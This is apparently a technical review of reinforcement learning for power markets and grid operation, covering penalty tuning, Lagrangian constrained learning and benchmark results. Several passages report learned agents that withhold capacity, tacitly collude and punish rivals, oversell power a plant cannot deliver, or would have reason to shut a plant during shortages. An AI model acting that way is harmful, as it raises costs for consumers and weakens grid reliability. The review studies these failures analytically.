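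*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found a similar effect in a simulated walking robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected rewards but massively violated its safety constraint, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to collect rewards. *CSPO* (2026) explains more generally that large coefficients can amplify the variance of the gradient and make policies overly conservative. In the battery trading experiments of *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025), large penalties for missing a state-of-charge target dominated the agent's estimates, so it gave too little weight to other rewards.

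The Texas simulations show how unpredictable the outcome can be. Vemula and Gajula trained home-battery agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In ten runs, they fixed the penalty at either $5,000 or $20,000 for each MWh a battery failed to supply in the first five hours of an outage. Half of the proposed training episodes started near recorded outages, so the agents encountered outages more often than they would in normal operation.

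The five runs at $20,000 differed only in their random starting conditions. On 2024 data from Houston, they produced:

| Run | Outages covered | Average state of charge | Yearly margin per home compared with a fixed 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 98.7% | −$93 |
| 2 | 86.3% | 96.2% | −$106 |
| 3 | 89.8% | 89.7% | −$81 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 56.5% | −$159 |
| 5 | 31.1% | 10.9% | −$200 |

The first run kept the batteries almost full and rarely traded. A simple rule that aimed to hold them near 90 percent gave similar results, covering 95.8 percent of outages with a margin $104 below that of the fixed 20 percent reserve. The fifth run also traded little, but left the batteries nearly empty. It did worse than the fixed reserve on both profit and coverage, although it had the same penalty as the first run.

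All ten learned policies, including those trained with the smaller penalty, earned less than the fixed reserve. A hand-written rule that raised the reserve when the forecast risk of an outage was high earned $10 more per home than the fixed reserve and covered 86.5 percent of outages, up from 75.0 percent. The gain in coverage is uncertain because it depends heavily on which storms the sample includes. Vemula and Gajula caution that they tested only one version of PPO with limited training, so other learning agents might do better.

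An excessive penalty can also drive human sellers away. ISO New England (ISO-NE), which runs the grid in the northeastern United States, charges power plants and batteries that have sold capacity if they deliver too little during a shortage. ISO-NE based the rate on the net cost of new capacity and the expected number of shortages (Geissler, 2026, *Pay-For-Performance Revisions*). The rate rose from $2,000 per MWh in 2018 to $9,337 in 2025. Energy prices during a shortage brought the total incentive to about $12,000 per MWh.

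In March 2026, ISO-NE proposed cutting the rate to $3,500, and it later said it intended the change to start on September 1. It was concerned that the higher rate could raise costs for consumers and lead useful plants to retire. In a 2022 review, when the rate was $3,500, it had already found that plants were available more often and started more reliably.

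## Bidding agents rewarded only for profit

Pan and colleagues trained bidding agents without a reliability charge like the one New England's penalty rate adds to a seller's profit. In the five-company PowerZooJax task, each company owns one power plant and its reward is its own profit. The simulator also records overloaded lines as a diagnostic, which doesn't affect training.

### From a bid to a profit

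The network has six lines and five buses, which are the points where plants, lines and customers connect. Each episode is one day of 48 half-hour auctions and uses British demand data. Before each auction, a company receives 12 numbers, including its own cost and previous output, the four latest average prices and a forecast of demand in the next half-hour. It does not see its rivals' bids or costs.

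The task splits each plant's output into three equal blocks. For each block the agent chooses a number m between 0 and 1, and the simulator sorts the three numbers so that later blocks never have a smaller markup. The bid is:

bid price = true cost × (1 + m × M)

M is the largest markup the task allows. Suppose M is 2 and a company has three 100 MW blocks that cost £20, £22 and £24 per MWh to run. If the agent chooses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it bids £28, £44 and £52.80.

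The operator then clears the auction as described earlier, with an added limit on how quickly each plant can change its output. If the resulting price at this company's bus is £45, it sells its first two blocks. They cost £4,200 an hour to run, so its profit for the half-hour is:

(£45 × 200 − £4,200) × 0.5 = £2,400

The third block stays idle although it costs only £24 to run. Bidding the block at cost would have let the company sell 300 MW, but the extra supply might have lowered the price. At any price below £38, the company would have earned less from 300 MW than it did from 200 MW. Pricing capacity so high that it does not run is called economic withholding, and it is profitable only for a company whose bids can move the price.

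### What the companies learned

Pan and colleagues trained the companies with a version of PPO in which each company learns from its own profit, although one shared neural network chooses all the bids. They compared the learned bidding with three fixed rules: bidding true cost, adding half the maximum markup, and adding the full maximum markup. The table gives the five companies' combined daily profit, averaged over five random seeds with 30 test days each.

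| Bidding rule | Normal conditions | 95% interval | 10% more demand | 5% less wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | £6,934 | £6,412 to £7,432 | £9,634 | £7,977 |
| Middle markup | £302,972 | £297,376 to £309,015 | £354,978 | £329,873 |
| Learned | £395,030 | £291,174 to £499,652 | £475,620 | £434,642 |
| Maximum markup | £597,864 | £587,181 to £609,873 | £702,906 | £650,409 |

The agents clearly learned to bid above cost. It is less certain that they reliably beat the middle markup rule, because the lower end of their interval is below that rule's average. Pan and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test compares 150 individual days from only five trained policies.

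Profit rose when the system was tighter. The learned policy earned 20 percent more when demand was 10 percent higher, and 10 percent more when there was less wind. The two fixed markups gained almost as much, earning 17 to 18 percent more with higher demand and 9 percent more with less wind. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on a learned response to scarcity, because it came from the companies selling more electricity and the operator having to accept more expensive blocks.

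The fixed rules also show that profit can change without changing how the grid runs. When every company raises its bids by the same percentage, the order of the bids stays the same, so the operator should run the same plants at the same output. The measured concentration of output among the companies was almost identical under all three rules, but profit under the maximum markup was 86 times the profit under true-cost bidding. Customers paid the difference, and the power flows were no more or less secure.

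The learned policy changed which plants ran. Output was slightly less concentrated, and limits on how fast plants can change their output were active in 35 percent of auctions, down from 58 percent under the fixed rules. Pan and colleagues do not report whether this affected security of supply.

### Limits of the bidding task

The task description does not give the value of the maximum markup, but it can be estimated from the prices on a sample day. When demand exceeded 800 MW, electricity cost about £75 per MWh under the maximum markup and £50 under the middle one. If the same plant set both prices, its true cost was about £25, and companies could bid up to three times their cost. The description includes no separate cap on the market price.

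Customers in the task do not reduce their demand when prices rise, which makes markups more profitable. The operator must meet demand exactly and none of the tests includes a plant failure, so a blackout cannot occur. Companies also cannot declare a plant unavailable, because they choose only the price of each block.

Pan and colleagues do not report an overload rate for this task. The auction keeps lines within their limits, so a correctly solved auction would produce no overloads whatever the companies bid. In their transmission task, however, an agent that minimises operating cost does overload lines.

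The results are also not evidence of collusion. Five companies acting independently can still charge more than cost if they are large enough to move the price, and Pan and colleagues did not calculate how much of the learned markup this could explain.

### Market power and collusion in other simulations

A second simulation was designed to separate the two explanations. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four generators on a seven-bus network in 18 versions of a market, with 100,000 auctions in each. Total capacity was 157 MW and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so there was no overall shortage. Prices still rose well above the competitive level when line limits kept cheap power from reaching some customers. Without line limits, markups were generally modest.

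Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three of the markets with line limits to test more closely for tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without any agreement. In one test, they forced a generator to pursue immediate profit. In the two low-demand markets, its rivals cut their bids in response, which reduced its profit, and later returned to their old bids. This punishment disappeared when the agents had almost no memory or concern for future profit.

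In the third market, which had higher demand, prices were also above the competitive level, but the rivals did not punish the generator. Line limits alone could explain the markup there. They probably explain part of the markup in the other two markets too, since bids stayed high even after the agents lost their memory.

Storage owners can withhold too. Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, simulated 48 identical batteries with a combined 2,400 MW of power and 7,200 MWh of storage, and varied the number of owners from one to 48. A single owner charged and discharged more slowly than a planner who minimised the system's fuel cost. This kept the gap between low and high prices wide, so the owner earned more while the system spent more on fuel. As the number of owners grew, their behaviour approached the planner's.

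This is good evidence that profit can serve the system when owners are small, but only by saving fuel. The simulation had no line limits or plant failures, so Brock and colleagues did not test whether a single owner would also hold back in an emergency.

### Evidence from Australian batteries

Some evidence of withholding comes from a real market, in Australia. Many battery owners there use bidding software from outside providers, and *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) linked 42 batteries to 11 such providers. Eschenbaum took individual five-minute auctions, lowered the price of capacity that a battery had priced too high to sell, and recalculated the results to see who would have gained or lost.

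In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the earnings of other owners' batteries on the same software. The pattern appeared only where one provider handled more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. This behavior cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year. As a check, Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups from batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well as the groups that shared software.

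The result depends on an estimate of what each battery's stored energy was worth later in the day. Eschenbaum also infers the software's behaviour from bids without seeing its code, and the study measures prices rather than shortages. Still, the evening peak is when a grid with a lot of solar power depends most on its batteries.

### Financial risk in a gas plant's bids

Some designers train bidding agents to avoid risk, but the risk is usually financial. In *MARS-DA*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a 100 MW gas plant with historical prices from PJM, a large market in the eastern United States. Every hour, their agent decides how much of the plant's capacity to sell a day ahead and leaves the rest for the real-time market. It blends recommendations from a "Safe" agent, which favors day-ahead sales, and a "Speculator", which favors real-time sales.

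In 2022 the combined agent earned $60.1 million, less than the $67.6 million of ordinary PPO, but its largest fall from an earlier peak was 2.8 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for PPO. From September 2024 to September 2025 it earned $4.45 million while PPO earned $1.46 million, and its largest fall was 8 percent, compared with 60 percent for PPO.

These results have no bearing on whether the plant helps the grid. The agent always sells the full 100 MW in one market or the other, and its choices do not affect prices. Its reward could even work against reliability in a more realistic setting:

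reward = profit / 1,000 − 2.5 × (profit / 100)²

The squared term penalizes large gains as much as large losses. With the published constants, the reward peaks at an hourly profit of $2. An hour of extreme prices, when the grid most needs the plant, would give a very poor reward, so an agent that could shut the plant down would have a reason to do so.

### When profit and reliability align

High prices in a shortage can also improve reliability, and some markets, including Texas, deliberately raise them when reserves run low. Under true-cost bidding, the five companies in PowerZooJax earned less than £9 a day per megawatt of peak demand, and the task does not charge them for staff, maintenance or construction, which real owners have to pay for. The chance of a very high price also gives owners a reason to repair plants quickly and keep batteries charged.

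Whether profit and reliability align depends partly on how much capacity one owner controls. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW, other plants can supply 850 MW at up to $100 per MWh, and batteries can supply 200 MW. The price cap and the shortage price are both $5,000 per MWh.

If 20 owners have 10 MW of batteries each, none can gain by holding back, because the remaining supply still covers demand. If one owner has all 200 MW, the operator needs at least 150 MW from that owner. The owner can offer everything at $5,000 per MWh, sell 150 MW and earn $750,000 in an hour, compared with $20,000 from selling all 200 MW at $100 per MWh. Offering only 140 MW would cause a blackout and earn less, $700,000, so the owner profits most by making electricity very expensive without causing a blackout.

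If another 100 MW of plant fails, supply is 50 MW short even with every battery running, so the price is $5,000 whatever the owners do. Each extra megawatt-hour earns $5,000 and reduces the blackout, so both the single owner and the 20 small ones earn the most by delivering all they can.

Advance sales can change the large owner's incentive. If it has already sold all 200 MW at a fixed price, bidding $5,000 in the first case means delivering only 150 MW and buying the other 50 MW for $250,000. It does better to offer its batteries at a low price. Companies that have sold much of their output in advance may gain from pushing prices down, for instance by running plants at a loss. *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market* (2026) therefore examines this strategy as well as withholding. *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets* (2025) found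 no earlier empirical study of such abuse that took advance sales into account.

None of this helps if the battery is already empty. Suppose an agent can sell its energy now for $150 per MWh or keep it for a possible shortage later in the evening. If no shortage comes, the energy will be worth little. At a shortage price of $5,000 per MWh, keeping it is more profitable only if the chance of a shortage is above 3 percent. If an outage costs customers $35,000 per MWh, as in the Texas estimate, keeping it is better for society at any chance above about 0.4 percent. When the chance is between 0.4 and 3 percent, even a small owner who knew the exact probability would sell too early.

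The owner must also lose money when it fails to deliver. In most American markets, a seller receives the day-ahead price for everything it has sold, then pays the real-time price for whatever it does not deliver. If it sold at $60 per MWh and the real-time price reaches $5,000 in a shortage, failing to deliver costs it $4,940 per MWh. On an ordinary day with a real-time price of $40, it keeps $20 per MWh without producing anything.

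In *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kwon and Kim (2026) encountered this problem in a simulated 100 MW plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. The plant's possible output depends on the water level, so an agent can easily sell power that the plant cannot produce. A penalty discouraged such sales but did not prevent them, because the agent traded it off against the revenue from those sales. Park and colleagues then restricted the agent to bids the plant could fulfil and corrected its commitments before settlement. Over 48 test days, this version earned $3,313 a day more than the version with the penalty, and its median undeliverable commitment was zero.

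## PowerZooJax: learned penalties for frequent and rare violations

A fixed penalty, like the one in Park and colleagues' pumped-storage simulation, can be too small to change an agent's behaviour. With a Lagrange multiplier, the training algorithm raises the penalty while the policy exceeds its cost budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

Pan and colleagues trained agents with learned multipliers in three PowerZooJax tasks. On a transmission network, where violations were common, these agents had no reserve shortfalls and far fewer line overloads than ordinary PPO agents. On two local networks, where violations were rare or soon became rare, they did worse than agents without a learned multiplier.

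### How training sets the multiplier

The method combines the expected reward R(π), the expected safety cost C(π) and the cost budget b in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

This can replace the constraint when an opponent looks at the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

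Training alternates between two steps:

1. With λ fixed, the agent improves its policy using the adjusted reward rₜ − λcₜ. It can ignore the term λb, which is the same for every policy.
2. With the policy fixed, the algorithm measures the average safety cost Ĉ over the latest episodes and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. The slope of L with respect to λ is b − C, so L falls when λ moves in the direction of C − b. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward violations. When the agent updates its policy with PPO, the method is called PPO-Lagrangian.

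A code example in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for the SafePO software library, starts λ at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.035 and a budget of 25. If the measured cost is 50, the rule above raises λ by 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875, to 0.876. The code then scores each action by its estimated effect on the reward, minus λ times its estimated effect on the safety cost, and divides the result by 1 + λ. After this update, the reward has 53 percent of the weight and the safety cost has 47 percent. At λ = 9, the reward would have only 10 percent.

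The multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy, so that the agent can adapt to each value before the next. Even then, results can be unreliable. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested two update rules on eight simulated robot tasks. The best multiplier depended on the task and the budget, and neither update rule was consistently better. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet its budget on average while some runs exceeded it.

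### What happens between violations

Pan and colleagues set the budget to zero when they used PPO-Lagrangian on the transmission network and on one of the local networks. Since safety costs are never negative, the update then becomes:

λ ← λ + ηĈ

The multiplier rises after a batch of episodes with violations, stays the same after a batch without them, and can never fall. At any point in training, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all the costs measured so far.

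If the agent cannot eliminate violations, the multiplier therefore keeps growing until training stops, and the reward matters less and less. The lemma described earlier guarantees a suitable finite multiplier only if some safe policy stays strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

With a positive budget, every batch without violations lowers λ by ηb. The battery in the worked example has a budget of one failure in ten years, or 1/3,650 per day. A batch of 48 days with one failure has a failure rate of 1/48 per day, so it raises λ by η(1/48 − 1/3,650). A batch without a failure lowers λ by η/3,650, so about 75 such batches are needed to cancel the effect of one failure.

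This decay lets the agent use its budget, but it also makes the policy unstable. When λ is above $20,000, the agent stops selling its reserve, failures stop and λ drifts down. Once λ falls below $20,000, the agent sells every day until enough failures push λ up again. Over a very long training run, it would sell on about 14 percent of days, as the budget allows. But at any given point in training, the policy would be either to sell every day or not to sell at all, so the final policy would depend on when the designer stopped training.

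### Cost and security on a transmission network

In the transmission task, one agent operates a standard test network with 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 generators. Every half-hour it chooses which generators should run and its preferred output for each. The simulator enforces limits on how quickly generators can start, stop and change output, then calculates a low-cost dispatch that takes the agent's preferences into account.

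The reward is the negative of operating cost, which covers fuel, start-ups and keeping plants running. The two safety costs are line overloads and reserve shortfalls. PPO trains on the reward alone, while PPO-Lagrangian also has to reduce both safety costs.

Pan and colleagues trained each for 20 million steps, or about 417,000 simulated days, and repeated this with five random seeds. They trained on British demand, wind and solar power data from April to December 2025 and tested on data from January to March 2026. Each trained policy ran for 50 test days.

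They also tested two simple rules. The "merit order" rule turns on the cheapest plants first until their capacity covers demand plus 5 percent, without accounting for line limits. The other rule keeps every plant on. Besides the normal test, Pan and colleagues used two stress splits, which are test sets with harsher conditions than in training. One cuts every line's limit to 85 percent of its normal value, and the other raises demand by 15 percent.

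| Conditions | Method | Operating cost per day | Half-hours short of reserve | Half-hours with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PPO | £1.58M | 7.3% | 35.5% |
| Normal | Merit order | £2.89M | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Normal | PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 5.9% |
| Normal | All plants on | £4.34M | 0% | 3.5% |
| Lower line limits | PPO | £1.57M | 5.5% | 49.3% |
| Lower line limits | Merit order | £2.89M | 1.0% | 33.7% |
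| Lower line limits | PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 15.6% |
| Lower line limits | All plants on | £4.34M | 0% | 5.0% |
| Higher demand | PPO | £1.82M | 8.9% | 41.2% |
| Higher demand | Merit order | £3.31M | 1.8% | 16.8% |
| Higher demand | PPO-Lagrangian | £3.78M | 0% | 8.9% |
| Higher demand | All plants on | £4.68M | 0% | 7.5% |

PPO learned a profit-first policy. During training, its operating cost fell while reserve shortfalls and overloads became more frequent. On an average test day under normal conditions, its schedule overloaded at least one line in 17 of the 48 half-hours and was short of reserve in three or four. The £1.58 million excludes the cost of damaged lines or lost supply, so a real operator could not treat the difference from the other methods as a saving.

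PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls in any of the three tests. It cost more than twice as much as PPO, but 19 percent less than keeping every plant on. Under normal conditions, it overloaded lines about half as often as the merit order rule but cost 21 percent more.

The overloads that remained under PPO-Lagrangian were small. The megawatts above each line's limit, summed over a day, averaged 248 for PPO and 1.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. For each half-hour with an overload, that is about 14.5 MW under PPO and 0.6 MW under PPO-Lagrangian. The learned penalty therefore reduced the severity of overloads far more than their frequency.

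Such small overloads suggest that PPO-Lagrangian learned to run lines close to the limits used in training. A penalty that starts at the limit gives the agent no reason to leave a margin. Running close to the limits would also explain why its overload rate rose from 5.9 to 15.6 percent when the limits fell, while the rate with every plant on rose only from 3.5 to 5.0 percent.

Some of the overloads may be unavoidable in this simulator. Its dispatch calculation includes the line limits, so an overload means the calculation did not find a solution within them. The running plants may have been unable to meet demand without an overload, or the calculation, which stops after 200 iterations, may not have finished. Pan and colleagues do not separate the two causes. If no policy can avoid every overload, the multiplier for overloads would have kept rising throughout training, which could be one reason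 for PPO-Lagrangian's high operating cost.

### How the reserve constraint works

The simulator counts reserve as the capacity of the running plants minus demand, and requires it to be at least 5 percent of demand. The shortfall in each half-hour is:

shortfall = max(0, 1.05 × demand − capacity of running plants)

Suppose demand is 4,000 MW and the running plants could produce up to 4,100 MW. The requirement is 4,200 MW, so the simulator records a shortfall of 100 MW, even though supply meets demand and no plant has failed. This is a headroom constraint like the one in the battery example.

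The constraint gives the training algorithm plenty of data. Each policy update uses 256 simulated days, which would contain about 900 half-hours with a reserve shortfall at the rate in PPO's normal test. In the battery example, most 48-day batches contain no call. The agent also receives its current reserve margin and a perfect forecast of demand for the next two hours.

Pan and colleagues describe reserve violations as "sparse and bursty", which fits the violations under the merit order rule better than those under PPO. Even under that rule, the system is short of reserve about once every two days, far more often than a major plant failure would draw on the reserve.

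The reserve penalty may not be what removed the shortfalls. Keeping more plants on reduces both overloads and reserve shortfalls, so the overload penalty could account for much of the improvement. PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls at any checkpoint during training, and Pan and colleagues did not train a version with only one of the two penalties.

The formula is also a rough measure of readiness. It appears to count the full capacity of every running plant, even if the plant could not increase its output in time or a full line would block its power. At a demand of 4,000 MW, the 5 percent margin is 200 MW, so losing one plant producing 300 MW would take more than the entire reserve. No plant fails in the tests, so the zero in the table shows that the agent met the requirement but does not directly measure whether customers would keep their supply after a failure.

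Small differences in the set-up can change the problem. PowerZoo's *TSO*, which documents a companion Python version of the task, lists a reserve budget of 5 instead of zero. With that budget, the multiplier would fall whenever the measured shortfall was below 5.

### Keeping voltage within limits

Another task uses a distribution network, the lower-voltage wires that carry power from a substation to customers. The network has 33 buses, and the agent controls six flexible loads, which are customers whose demand it can cut or postpone by up to two hours. The reward is the negative of the power lost as heat in the wires. The safety cost is the number of buses whose voltage is below 94 percent or above 106 percent of the normal level.

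Pan and colleagues trained the agents for 3 million steps. The table shows totals for 250 test days, 50 for each of five seeds, calculated from their published rates. Each half-hour that a bus is outside the limits counts as one violation. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The droop rule adjusts each flexible load based on the voltage at its own bus.

| Method | Energy lost per day | Violations in 250 days |
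|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.94 MWh | 4 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 MWh | 35 |
| SAC | 2.32 MWh | 657 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 MWh | 208 |
| Droop rule | 2.86 MWh | 845 |
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 2,480 |

Ordinary PPO had no penalty for voltage violations but had only 4, or 0.0003 per half-hour. PPO-Lagrangian had 208, or 0.0173 per half-hour, and also lost more energy.

PPO and Sauté PPO nearly eliminated violations within the first half of training. Pan and colleagues argue that violations this rare give the multiplier's update only a sparse signal, and that PPO-Lagrangian then settles on a cautious policy that saves less energy and has more bad days.

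One reason PPO did so well is that its reward already favoured good voltage. Energy losses and voltage mostly improved together in Pan and colleagues' results, although they present the two as competing goals. In their network equations, the voltage drop along a line is roughly proportional to the power flowing through it, and the energy loss is roughly proportional to the square of that flow. Where the main risk is low voltage, cutting demand therefore improves both by reducing the flow.

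However, PPO and Sauté PPO also cut about 17 MWh of customer demand a day and postponed another 11 MWh, while reducing losses by less than 1 MWh. Customers never get the 17 MWh back, and neither the reward nor the safety cost includes it. PPO-Lagrangian cut and postponed much less demand, which may explain part of its poorer voltage results. If the reward had penalized unserved demand, PPO might not have come out ahead.

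### Sauté PPO: showing the agent its remaining budget

An ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent doesn't know how much of its cost budget it has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this information to the state. Without discounting, the remaining budget z starts at the full budget d and falls with each safety cost:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ, with z₀ = d

They also change the reward so that the agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero and a large fixed penalty at every step once z falls below zero. If a battery may miss its reserve requirement for two half-hours a day, for example, an agent that has missed it twice can learn to be more careful than one that has not missed it yet. As the penalty grows, the best policy approaches one that stays within the budget in practically every episode, which is stricter than staying within it on average.

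Pan and colleagues describe only part of this method. Their Sauté PPO adds the remaining budget to the agent's inputs and then trains with plain PPO, and they do not mention the change to the reward. They also set the budget at 192 violations, although the network has only about 10 a day without any control. The extra input therefore stays close to its starting value all day, and the agent could hardly ever use up its budget, so the large penalty would make no difference even if the code included it.

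This version is therefore close to ordinary PPO with one nearly constant input, and the two methods' energy losses are almost identical. The result shows little about how the full method would perform with a tight budget.

Later work has looked at how to choose the budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) changes the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the agent learns. A method by Castellano and colleagues, described in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), learns the smallest budget a task requires. The method's guarantee on how much data it needs assumes that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so very rare failures are difficult for it too.

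The remaining budget would not help much with the reserve call in the worked example, because it records past failures but does not indicate that a call is coming.

### Twelve devices under tighter limits

The resource-coordination task has 12 agents on a distribution network with 141 buses. Four agents control batteries, four control solar inverters, and four control flexible loads. Each agent sees the voltage at its own bus and four nearby buses, plus the lowest, highest and average voltage on the network. All 12 share one reward, the negative of the power lost in the wires.

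Pan and colleagues trained two versions of multi-agent PPO with fixed penalties of 4 and 8 for voltage violations. A PPO-Lagrangian version used one learned multiplier for three safety costs: voltage violations, line overloads, and a "resource" cost for events such as a battery reaching its energy limit or an inverter wasting available solar power.

Under normal conditions, voltage violations hardly occur even without control, so Pan and colleagues also tested the trained policies with a narrower voltage range (96 to 104 percent of normal) and, separately, with higher demand. The last three columns give the average number of half-hours per day with a violation.

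| Method | Power lost | Normal | Narrower voltage range | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty 4 | 0.1974 MW | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| PPO, penalty 8 | 0.1974 MW | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Droop rule | 0.2031 MW | 0 | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.2051 MW | 0.007 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| No control | 0.2052 MW | 0 | 8.73 | 0.93 |

Doubling the penalty made no visible difference. This would be expected if violations were as rare in training as in the normal test, because a penalty has no effect on an agent that never incurs it. When the voltage range narrowed, the fixed-penalty agents still had 44 percent fewer violations than the uncontrolled network. Most of this reduction probably came from the reward, since the agents supplied reactive power locally to reduce losses. Reactive power does no useful work, but the current carrying it still heats the wires and lowers the voltage.

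PPO-Lagrangian barely improved on the uncontrolled network. Their power losses were statistically indistinguishable, and PPO-Lagrangian had only 9 percent fewer violations with the narrower voltage range. Its single violation in 150 normal test days is too little evidence to compare it with the other methods on that test.

In this task, agents with fixed safety penalties in the reward did better than agents with a learned multiplier, even though the benchmark's own guidelines tell users not to use such penalties. PowerZoo's *Reward and Cost Split* says they cannot guarantee that the agent meets the constraint.

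### Is a sparse signal to blame?

A sparse signal alone does not explain why PPO-Lagrangian did worse than PPO on both losses and voltage in the 33-bus network. With a zero budget, the multiplier stops rising when violations stop, but it never falls. If it stopped early at a low value, PPO-Lagrangian should have behaved much like PPO, which in effect has a multiplier of zero.

A multiplier that grew too large seems unlikely to be the cause. Pan and colleagues used a multiplier learning rate of 0.00002 in this task. Training involved about 488 policy updates. Suppose each was followed by one multiplier update, and the agent never improved on the uncontrolled network's 9.9 violations a day. The multiplier would then have risen by:

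488 × 0.00002 × 9.9 ≈ 0.1

At that penalty per violation, PPO-Lagrangian's remaining 0.8 violations a day would subtract about 0.08 from the reward, while power losses would subtract about 4.8. Unless the multiplier started high, the penalty was too small to directly make the agent so cautious.

On the transmission network, the multiplier learning rate was 0.005, or 250 times as high, and the safety cost was measured in megawatts instead of a count of buses. If an early policy overloaded lines as badly as the finished PPO policy, one update would raise the overload multiplier by 0.005 × 248, or about 1.2. The penalty for another such day would then be about twice the reward's entire operating-cost term. So the transmission agent could face a strong penalty almost immediately, while the voltage agent might never face one. Pan and colleagues did not test either task with other rates, so their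 results cannot separate the effect of rare violations from that of slow updates.

In their robot experiments, Spoor and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rescaling the updates so that reward and safety cost had equal influence at λ = 1 in every task. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for another software library, also warns that results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

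Differences in the neural networks are a less likely explanation. PPO-Lagrangian used a different type of network from ordinary PPO and limited its actions differently, but Sauté PPO shared both changes and still matched PPO's energy losses.

Noisy estimates of safety cost may have caused the trouble instead. A PPO-Lagrangian agent needs to predict how each action will affect future violations, and when violations are rare, its predictions may be mostly noise. Some training code also rescales these predictions to a standard size, which would magnify the noise. The sparse signal would then still be the underlying cause, but it would harm training through the policy update rather than the multiplier. Chance could also have contributed, since each result comes from only five trained policies, and a single bad one could account for many of the 208 violations.

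In the resource-coordination task, the shared multiplier is another possible explanation. OmniSafe lists tasks with several safety costs among those that are difficult for Lagrangian methods. Batteries can reach their energy limits on ordinary days, and the resulting resource cost can push up the shared multiplier. That increases the penalty for all three kinds of violation, so the agents have a reason to use their devices less, even when using them more would improve the voltage. The problem would then be a frequent signal from the resource constraint rather than the voltage constraint. This is consistent with the agents using their devices less than the fixed-penalty agents did.

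The tasks also differ in whether the reward conflicts with safety. On the transmission network, running fewer plants saves money but reduces reserve, so the agent needs a penalty to keep enough plants on. On the two distribution networks, lower losses usually come with better voltage, so a penalty adds little. None of the three tasks combines the transmission network's conflict between reward and safety with the rarity of voltage violations on the distribution networks, as a rare reserve call would.

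A clearer test would keep the task and the learning rates the same and vary only how often violations occur. Training the 33-bus agent with a range of fixed multipliers, as Spoor and colleagues did for their robots, would show whether any penalty works better than none. The budget would also matter. PowerZoo's *DSO*, the documentation for the Python version of this task, lists a budget of 5 instead of zero. Ordinary PPO easily stays within that budget, so the multiplier could fall to zero.

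### How harsh the stress splits are

The stress splits are moderate changes to ordinary days, with demand 15 percent higher or line limits 15 percent lower. Either change would put pressure on an operator, but the agent sees the new demand and line loading in its inputs from the first half-hour. No generator or line fails in the transmission tests, so they include nothing like the sudden loss of Kogan Creek.

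The data-centre task can simulate a loss of grid connection, but none of its listed test sets includes this. The closest test set reduces the capacity of the backup diesel generator. In the normal test, no method ran short of power, not even a simple rule that leaves everything on.

The number of test days also limits what we can conclude from the zeros. Even if all 250 transmission test days were different, there would be about a 61 percent chance that none included an event as rare as the battery example's reserve call, and a 93 percent chance that none included an event that occurs once in ten years.

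## RL2Grid and SafeOR-Gym: how constrained learners perform elsewhere

Some tasks in RL2Grid, the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, include random line outages, which PowerZooJax's transmission tests do not. RL2Grid also has constrained versions of its tasks with separate safety costs. In the published tests of these versions, the constrained agents ran the grid worse than the unconstrained ones.

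### A month of grid operation in RL2Grid

Each episode lasts about a month, or around 8,000 five-minute steps. In the main tasks, the agent acts as the grid operator. It redirects power by switching lines on or off and by changing how equipment connects inside substations. These changes cost almost nothing, but a single substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000 possible layouts. In other tasks, the agent changes the output of power plants, which is expensive.

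Lines can go out of service for scheduled maintenance, which appears in the agent's inputs beforehand, or because a random process disconnects them without warning, as a storm might. After a random disconnection, the agent has to wait several steps before it can reconnect the line.

The episode ends early if generation falls below demand or part of the grid is cut off from the rest. The main score is the survival rate, the share of the month the grid kept running.

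The reward combines a bonus for every step survived, a term for spare line capacity that turns negative during overloads, and a deduction for operating costs. It therefore already encourages reliability, whereas the bidding agents' rewards are purely financial.

The constrained versions add one of two safety costs, calculated at every step:

supply cost = 1 if generation is below demand, plus 1 if part of the grid is cut off

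overload cost = number of overloaded lines + number of lines disconnected because of an overload

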